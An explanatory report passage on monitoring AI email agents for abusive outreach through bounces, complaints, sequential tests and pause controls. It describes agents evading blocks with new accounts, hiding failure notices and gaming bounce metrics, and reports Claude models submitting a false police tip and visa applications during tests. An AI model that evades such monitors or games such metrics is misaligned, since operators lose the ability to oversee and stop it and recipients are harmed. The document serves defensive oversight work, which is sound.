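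| Registration details | Registrars, and partly anyone who looks up DNS records | They use the same reseller or privacy service |
| The agent's run | The operator | They wouldn't, unless the operator's records are wrong |

Comparing senders' recipient lists can reveal a campaign even when no two senders write to the same person. Independent companies that sell to dentists would contact some of the same dentists by chance. If 50 senders cover most of the dentists in a region and no dentist hears from more than one of them, the senders probably divided one list among themselves. Only someone who can see the mail of many senders would notice this.

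The strongest link between senders is the agent's run, meaning everything the agent does under one instruction. The record of tool calls shows that the same agent used all 50 mailboxes, so Smith doesn't have to infer from similar wording or shared name servers that they belong to one campaign. Smith can then combine the mailboxes' totals to calculate one rate each for bounces, complaints, opt-outs and angry replies. A mailbox provider sees only the part of the run that reached its own users, and may not know that the senders are related.

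Pooling works even when most complaints never reach Smith, although 50 empty Gmail dashboards provide nothing to pool. Suppose that only a fifth of all complaints reach Smith, through Yahoo's and Microsoft's feedback loops. The abusive campaign would then produce 12 visible complaints on average, and the clean one 1. If Smith stops any campaign with four or more visible complaints, Smith will miss the abusive one about once in 400 times and wrongly stop the clean one about once in 50.

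The main weakness is that the pool can miss mail an agent sends from an account it opened itself. As Willison noticed with the AI Village agents, an agent with a browser can register for webmail on its own. The pool would include those messages only if the operator's software records what the agent does in the browser as well as what it sends through the mail tool.

### New senders soon after a block

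A complaint rate means little until an agent has sent many messages, but a single new account can be informative. If a provider blocks an agent's mailbox for spam, the agent can stop, correct the fault, appeal, or carry on under another name. Opening a new account and continuing with the same list suggests that it chose the last option, and shows how it responds to a refusal whether or not any recipient complains about the new account. Registering the account under a false name is worse, and can be a crime in the US once the mail reaches certain volumes.

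The account provider or registrar records when the account or domain was created, so Smith can compare that date with the date of the block without relying on the agent's own log. A useful rule would be to let the agent use only senders that a person has approved, and to pause the run if any other new sender appears.

Timing alone isn't enough to identify abuse, because legitimate senders also switch services after a block. Suppose a charity's agent emails receipts to donors through a sending service. Another customer on the same IP address sends spam, a blocklist adds the address, and several mailbox providers start refusing the receipts. That afternoon, the charity's administrator opens an account with a different service and tells the agent to use it. The log would contain a block, a new account and more mail to the same people within a few hours.

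The details differ from those of an evasion, though. The charity still writes from its own domain, so anyone can still block it. The donors expect the receipts. A person ordered the change, and the refusal messages list the shared address as the reason, not the charity's mail. The opt-out list should also move to the new service. If it doesn't, the change affects people who opted out as an evasion would, even if nobody intended it.

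Receivers can't check most of these details, which limits how harshly they can treat new senders. Ramachandran and colleagues rejected blocking every new IP address because legitimate mail servers sometimes change theirs. The agent that wrote to Schneier used another provider's relay after many servers had refused its own. This case is harder to judge because the agent went around a block but kept the same name and said openly what it had done. Smith would have a clearer case if, after a spam block, the agent had invented a new company name, left the opt-out list behind and resumed at the next address.

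## Judging an agent by these signals

Suppose Smith has pooled the bounces, complaints, opt-outs and blocks from every sender the agent used. To conclude from them that the agent is sending abusive outreach, and to stop it, Smith relies on four premises:

1. Abusive outreach raises the signals.
2. Legitimate outreach raises them less often.
3. The agent cannot rewrite them.
4. They reach Smith in time.

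If either of the first two is false, a high rate is not evidence of abuse. If the third is false, Smith may be reading a record that the agent has edited. If the fourth is false, the campaign may be over before Smith sees anything.

### Comparing abusive and legitimate outreach

Only some kinds of abuse raise bounce and complaint rates. Emails to guessed addresses bounce, and pestered strangers complain, but a convincing false invoice raises neither rate. These signals are therefore much better evidence of careless or unwanted outreach than of fraud.

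The second premise compares abusive campaigns with honest ones, so a few honest senders with many bounces don't refute it. It fails only if honest campaigns reach the same levels about as often as abusive ones. To check this, Smith needs figures from the company's own legitimate runs, which can look surprisingly bad. AWS's advice on reducing bounces covers new systems that send test messages to addresses that can't receive mail, and automatic notifications that go to such addresses. An agent under test could have a 60% bounce rate without emailing any strangers. AWS offers a mailbox simulator for such tests.

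If 30% of an abusive agent's messages bounce and 5% of a normal agent's do, a message from the abusive agent is six times as likely to bounce, so each bounce is evidence of abuse. Each delivery is mild evidence that the agent is normal, because 95% of a normal agent's messages arrive and only 70% of an abusive agent's do.

### Which records the agent can reach

A late bounce can leave two records, one in the provider's log and one in the mailbox that receives the failure notice. An agent that manages the mailbox can delete only the notice. Amazon SES can report bounces by email or through a notification service connected to the customer's own software. If Smith relies on email and the agent deletes the notices, the dashboard will still show the overall bounce rate, but AWS won't supply a complete list of the addresses that failed.

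| Record | Who holds it | Could the agent alter or hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce rate at Amazon SES | AWS | No |
| Gmail spam rate | Google | No |
| Bounce event sent to Smith's software | Smith | Only if it can change that software or its data |
| Late failure notice | The mailbox at the return address | Yes, if it manages the mailbox |
| Yahoo complaint report | The mailbox that the domain's owner registered | Yes, if it can open the mailbox |
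| A recipient's reply | The mailbox that sent the message | Yes, if it manages the mailbox |

Even an honest agent can miss a failure. Nylas, which hosts mailboxes for AI agents, queues messages that arrive too fast. A mail program that submits one of these gets the usual `250` reply and treats the message as sent. In rare cases the message then fails, and Nylas reports this only to the customer's software. The mail program gets no bounce notice, and Nylas doesn't keep a copy in the Sent folder.

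The third premise therefore holds for records that another company keeps, as long as Smith reads them from that company directly. But an agent can still influence its bounce rate by choosing whom to email, even if it can't alter the record.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The fourth premise failed in a case from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

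On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, asked for information about an unsolved killing. Claude filled in the form and wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

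The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and the site never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police nine days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

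The first three premises held in this case. The message was bad, the filter caught it, and Claude could not change the site's record. But a web form has no equivalent of a bounce notice or a feedback loop. Claude had also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so anyone who read the tip could not have replied.

Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts, not through an external signal. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The transcript of the Philadelphia run already contained the false tip in July, so a same-day check could have found it.

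An Anthropic model also submitted 19 US visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. Anthropic told the State Department about them in October 2026, more than 13 months after the first. The department did not process any of the 20 because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Again, the recipient had dealt with the forms without alerting the company that ran the model.

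Bounces, complaints and blocks occur only after a message has been sent, so they can't prevent the first bad one, but a check inside the operator's own system can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its internal tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An operator could put a similar check in front of the tool that sends email.

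### How long each signal takes

| Signal | Usual delay | What can delay it further or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal during the exchange | Seconds | A queue, which at Nylas can hold a message for up to 90 seconds |
| Late failure notice | Minutes or hours | An agent that manages the mailbox |
| Complaint through a feedback loop | Hours or days, since the recipient has to read the message first | A provider without a feedback loop for individual complaints, such as Gmail |
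| Gmail spam rate | About a day | Too little mail for Google to show a figure |
| Review by a sending service | Until the rate passes the service's limit | A notice to an address that nobody checks |
| Written objection | Hours or days | An agent that misreads or deletes it |
| Spam label on a web form | No fixed time | No route back to the sender |

Google usually updates Postmaster Tools within 24 hours, but says it can take longer. The sending service Customer.io, in its guide *Google Postmaster Tools*, puts the usual lag at 24 to 48 hours and warns that a spike on one day may come from mail sent earlier. If Smith's agent ran two campaigns that week, Smith could easily blame the wrong one.

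Whether a signal arrives in time also depends on how fast the agent sends:

**messages sent before the signal arrives = sending speed × delay**

With a delay of 48 hours, an agent that sends 20 messages a day will send 40 before Smith learns anything, and one that sends 1,000 a day will send 2,000. Nylas lets paying customers send five messages a second, so an agent using it could finish a 500-message campaign in 100 seconds, probably before the first late failure notice arrives. Smith can't speed up Google's dashboard, but can make the agent send 20 messages, wait a day and check the results before continuing.

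### A running test on bounces

A bounce rate means little after ten messages, when one bad address moves it by ten percentage points. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such cases. The test keeps a running score that rises with each bounce and falls with each delivery, and it ends when the score reaches an upper or lower limit.

Smith has to choose four numbers. Suppose that 5% of messages bounce in a normal run and 30% in an abusive one, and that Smith accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of clearing an abusive run. Then:

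- a bounce adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 1.79;
- a delivery adds ln(0.70 ÷ 0.95) = −0.31;
- the alarm is at ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 4.60;
- the test clears the run at −4.60.

In this example, the agent's tenth message sets off the alarm:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Delivered | Bounced | Delivered | Delivered | Bounced | Delivered | Bounced | Delivered | Delivered | Bounced |
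| Score | −0.31 | 1.49 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 2.67 | 2.36 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 5.33 |

If the tenth message had arrived, the score would have been 3.24 and the test would have continued. Any four bounces in the first ten messages set off the alarm, but three spread over the ten, as here, do not. The order matters because three bounces in the first five messages give a score of 4.76, which is enough for an alarm. An agent with no bounces is cleared after 16 deliveries. By Wald's approximation, an abusive run takes about 14 messages on average to set off the alarm, and a normal run takes about 22 to clear.

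Duan, Chen and colleagues had already applied this test to outgoing spam in *Detecting Spam Zombies by Monitoring Outgoing Messages* (2012). Their system, SPOT, looked for hijacked computers in two months of Florida State University mail from 2005. Its score rose when a filter classified a message as spam and fell otherwise. SPOT flagged 132 of 440 internet addresses on the university's network. The researchers confirmed 110 of these as hijacked because the machines had sent a known virus, and judged another 16 likely hijacked because nearly all their mail was spam. They also found seven hijacked machines that SPOT had missed.

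SPOT did much better than fixed limits. An alarm for more than 30 spam messages in an hour missed 53 hijacked machines. Another, for machines that sent at least six messages in an hour, more than half of them spam, missed 51. Duan and colleagues add that a spammer who learns a fixed limit can stay just below it. A spammer can't avoid SPOT by sending slowly, because the test counts messages, not time. Duan and colleagues report that more than 80% of the detections took only three messages, although by their own formula three spam messages score 4.51, just below the alarm threshold.

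These results don't carry over to bounces. SPOT assumed that the filter would classify 90% of a hijacked machine's messages as spam and 20% of a normal machine's. That is a gap of 70 percentage points, compared with 25 between 30% and 5%. The filter also classified messages by their content, while a bounce depends mostly on the address.

#### Where the test goes wrong

The formula assumes that the results are independent. Suppose the agent begins with four people at foo.com and gets the company's address format wrong. The first three bounces bring the score to 5.38 and set off the alarm, but they all come from one mistake. SPOT had a similar problem, because messages from one spam campaign probably share a template and go out together. Duan and colleagues give this as one possible reason its error rates exceeded the 1% they had set. Smith can reduce the problem by counting only one result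 per receiving domain and by shuffling the list so that the oldest or worst addresses don't all come first.

Late bounce notices cause a different error. When the server accepts a message, the score drops by 0.31, and if the message bounces that evening, Smith has to add 2.10 to correct the score. It is simpler to wait a few hours before counting a message as delivered.

The 1% error rate also applies to each round of the test. SPOT starts a new round after clearing a machine because a hijacker could take it over later. Smith should do the same, since an agent can move on to worse addresses. But a normal campaign of 500 messages would go through about 22 rounds, so the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 20%. Smith can reduce that chance by choosing a lower error rate, but detection would then be slower.

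The test is also lenient towards moderately bad lists. On average, the score rises only if more than about 15% of messages bounce. Each round would usually clear the earlier 500-message campaign, even though 8% of its messages bounced, so Smith needs both the test and an ordinary limit on the bounce rate.

### How often an alarm is right

When abuse is rare, most of an alarm's alerts can be false even if it rarely fires on honest agents. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 1% are abusive, and the alarm fires on 60% of the abusive runs and 3% of the others. It therefore flags 60 abusive runs and 297 honest ones.

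| | Abusive runs | Other runs | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Runs with an alarm | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Runs with an alarm and an independent second signal | 30 | About 15 | 67% |
| Runs with an alarm and a correlated second signal | 48 | About 119 | 29% |

Only 17% of the alarms are correct. Suppose Smith then checks for a second signal, independent of the first, that appears in 50% of abusive runs and 5% of others. Because this signal is ten times as likely in abusive runs, the odds of abuse rise from 60:297 to 600:297 when both signals are present. That means 67% of the runs with both signals are abusive, but Smith now catches only 30 of the 100 abusive runs.

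A second signal adds less when it is correlated with the first. A neglected donor list can produce both hard bounces and spam-trap hits, because both come from old addresses, so a charity with the first problem is quite likely to have the second. The last row assumes that, among runs that have already set off the alarm, the second signal appears in 80% of the abusive ones and 40% of the others. Because the signal is only twice as likely under abuse, the share of abusive runs rises to just 29%. A new email account that nobody approved, for example, would be a better second signal because it has a different cause from bounces.

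The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of runs are abusive. If 10% were, 69% of single alarms would be right, but only 2% would be right if the share were 0.1%. Smith can estimate the true share by reading a random sample of runs, including some without an alarm, because 40 abusive runs in the example set off no alarm.

False alarms take time to check. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 60 hours to check all 357 alarms, or about an hour for every abusive run found. That may be worthwhile. But if every alarm shut an agent down for good, Smith would end 297 legitimate runs to stop 60 abusive ones.

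### Mailbox services for agents

Companies that sell mailboxes for agents set their own limits, which largely determine how much an agent can send before anyone reacts. The table shows the published limits and the least time a customer would need to send 500 pitches.

| Service and plan | Sending limit | Time for 500 pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Nylas, Free | 20 a day per account, with up to three accounts | 9 days |
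| Nylas, Essentials | 10,000 a month, with no daily limit per account | About two minutes |
| Nylas, Pro | 50,000 a month included, then a charge for more | About two minutes |
| AgentMail, for an agent that signed itself up | 10 a day, only to the person attached to the account | Not possible |
| AgentMail, Free | 100 a day | 5 days |
| AgentMail, Developer | 1,000 a day and 10,000 a month | Within a day |
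| AgentMail, Startup | 15,000 a day and 150,000 a month | Within a day |

The strictest rule applies to agents that sign themselves up. According to AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?*, such an agent can email only its attached human until that person verifies or claims the account. This partly closes the loophole Willison noticed, in which an agent with a browser opens its own mailbox, but an agent could still try a less careful provider.

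Nylas has changed how it judges senders. In June 2026 it paused accounts at a complaint rate of 0.5%, according to Muhammad's *Protecting Sender Reputation When Agents Send Email*. Nylas also published the 5% and 10% bounce levels given earlier. Its current page recommends a complaint rate under 0.1% but no longer gives the levels at which it pauses sending. This prevents an agent from aiming just below them, but it also prevents Smith from planning around them.

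The way Nylas calculates the rates has consequences for operators:

- It measures each sending domain over the past 24 hours and pools all the agents on it, so one bad agent can stop the others.
- It now counts refusals for policy reasons as hard bounces, along with nonexistent addresses. A rise may therefore have nothing to do with the address list.
- It leaves Gmail recipients out of the complaint rate.
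- It doesn't measure domains that send very little.

AgentMail advises customers with 1,000 emails to send 10 from each of 100 inboxes, because this improves delivery. Ten emails are too few to judge an inbox by, but pooling the results from all the inboxes solves this problem. AgentMail weighs bounces and complaints across the customer's whole account.

A limit on new contacts targets abusive outreach better than a limit on messages. The mailbox service Mails.ai's help page *Send limits, and the error codes behind them* describes a daily cap on the number of new people an agent can email. Sending 200 replies to existing customers doesn't use up the cap, but emailing 200 strangers does. Mails.ai customers can also restrict an agent to a list of approved domains.

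### Responding in order of severity

Since most single alarms may be false, Smith should start with a response that does little harm if the agent is innocent.

The mildest response is to slow the agent down. This delays legitimate messages without blocking them, and it gives slower signals time to arrive. Smith should set the limit outside the agent. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* recommends sending every message through a single function, which applies an hourly cap and forwards only approved messages. One reason it gives is that the platform "can't judge intent".

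The next step is to pause sending, for example if the alarm continues at the slower speed or an independent signal appears. Amazon SES customers can automate this. The procedure in AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for your entire Amazon SES account* works as follows:

1. Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, tracks the account's bounce rate or complaint rate.
2. When the rate passes a level that the customer has chosen, CloudWatch raises an alarm and sends a notification.
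3. The notification starts a small program.
4. The program turns off sending for the account.

AWS recommends setting alarms below 5% for bounces and 0.1% for complaints, the levels at which it starts a review. Suppose Smith sets the bounce alarm at 3%. In the earlier example, colleagues' ordinary mail brought the account's bounce rate down to 1.7%, so the alarm would not go off. Smith would need an alarm based on the agent's own rate. According to AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending*, customers can also pause a single configuration set, a group of messages with the same settings. If the agent's mail has its own set, Smith can stop it without stopping everyone else's.

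The automatic pause has two other gaps. It covers only one of Amazon's geographic regions, so an agent with access to a second region could keep sending from there. Anyone with the right permission can also turn sending back on with a single command. The agent's login should therefore allow it only to send mail, and only from one region.

Other services control the restart more tightly. At Sequenzy, a small sending service, only an owner or administrator can lift a pause, and the service records who did. After a limited number of automatic restarts, its support staff have to look at the account.

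During the pause, a person should read the messages and the goal that Smith gave the agent. If one message in ten contains an invented endorsement, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. To recognise it, the reviewer has to check each claim against the facts. The reviewer should also find out where the agent got the addresses and whether the goal led it to contact strangers. An instruction to get 20 customers by Friday, with no limit on whom to contact, could cause the same problem with a different agent.

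The last step is to stop the run, which makes sense when the review has found deception, outreach Smith never wanted, or an attempt to get around a block. Smith should revoke the agent's access to every mailbox and sending service, because telling the agent to stop leaves that access in place. Smith also has to keep the opt-out list and write to people who received false claims.

The order isn't rigid. If the agent sends a false invoice, Smith should stop the agent at once, whatever its bounce rate. But a pause can be too severe for an agent that sends donation receipts or password resets, since people are waiting for those messages. At Nylas, a pause affects every agent on the domain, so it would be better for Smith to send outreach from a separate domain and keep that domain's results in the pool.

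### Privacy

The bounce test needs very little personal information. For privacy reasons, Duan and colleagues had no access to the text of the university's emails. They worked with the time of each message, the address of the sending machine and the results of the spam and virus checks. Smith's test needs only the receiving domain and the delivery result.

Complaints and replies are more sensitive. A complaint report can identify someone who wanted to be left alone, and a reply to a charity's appeal may mention an illness or a debt. The agent rarely needs these details. The sending tool can block further mail to someone who complained without telling the agent about the complaint, so the agent can't write back to apologise or argue. AgentMail already blocks further mail to people who have complained.

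Human review is the most intrusive step, because a person reads what the agent and its recipients wrote to each other. This is another reason not to review every message by default. Smith can begin with the messages the agent sent and open the replies only if a question remains.

### When the agent works to lower the rate

An agent told to keep its bounce rate under 2% may well look for better addresses, but it can also reach the target without treating anyone better. It could write mainly to Gmail users, whose complaints never enter Nylas's rate, or add extra messages that are certain to arrive. If 30% of its outreach bounces, it could usually avoid the alarm in the running test by sending slightly more than one extra message for every real pitch.

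Some services let an agent check its own sending reputation. MultiMail's *Protect deliverability at the platform level* describes an agent that reads its mailbox's reputation score before a campaign and adjusts by sending less, pausing or switching mailboxes. Sending less is a reasonable reaction to a poor score, but switching mailboxes gets the same pitch to the same people from a mailbox with a cleaner record.

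The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. If its developer trains it to reduce complaints, the training rewards whatever recipients don't report, including lies they believe. The AI Village agents checked that their thank-you emails had been sent, but didn't check whether anyone wanted them. An agent that checks its own bounce rate similarly learns only whether its emails were delivered.

Smith can hide the rates from the agent and let the sending tool enforce the limits. That removes the easiest way to tune a campaign to the metric, although the agent may still learn something when the tool refuses to send. Smith can also calculate the rates without people who already know the company. If the agent sends 100 pitches to strangers, of which 30 bounce, and 110 updates to existing customers, of which none do, its bounce rate is 14% overall but 30% among strangers.
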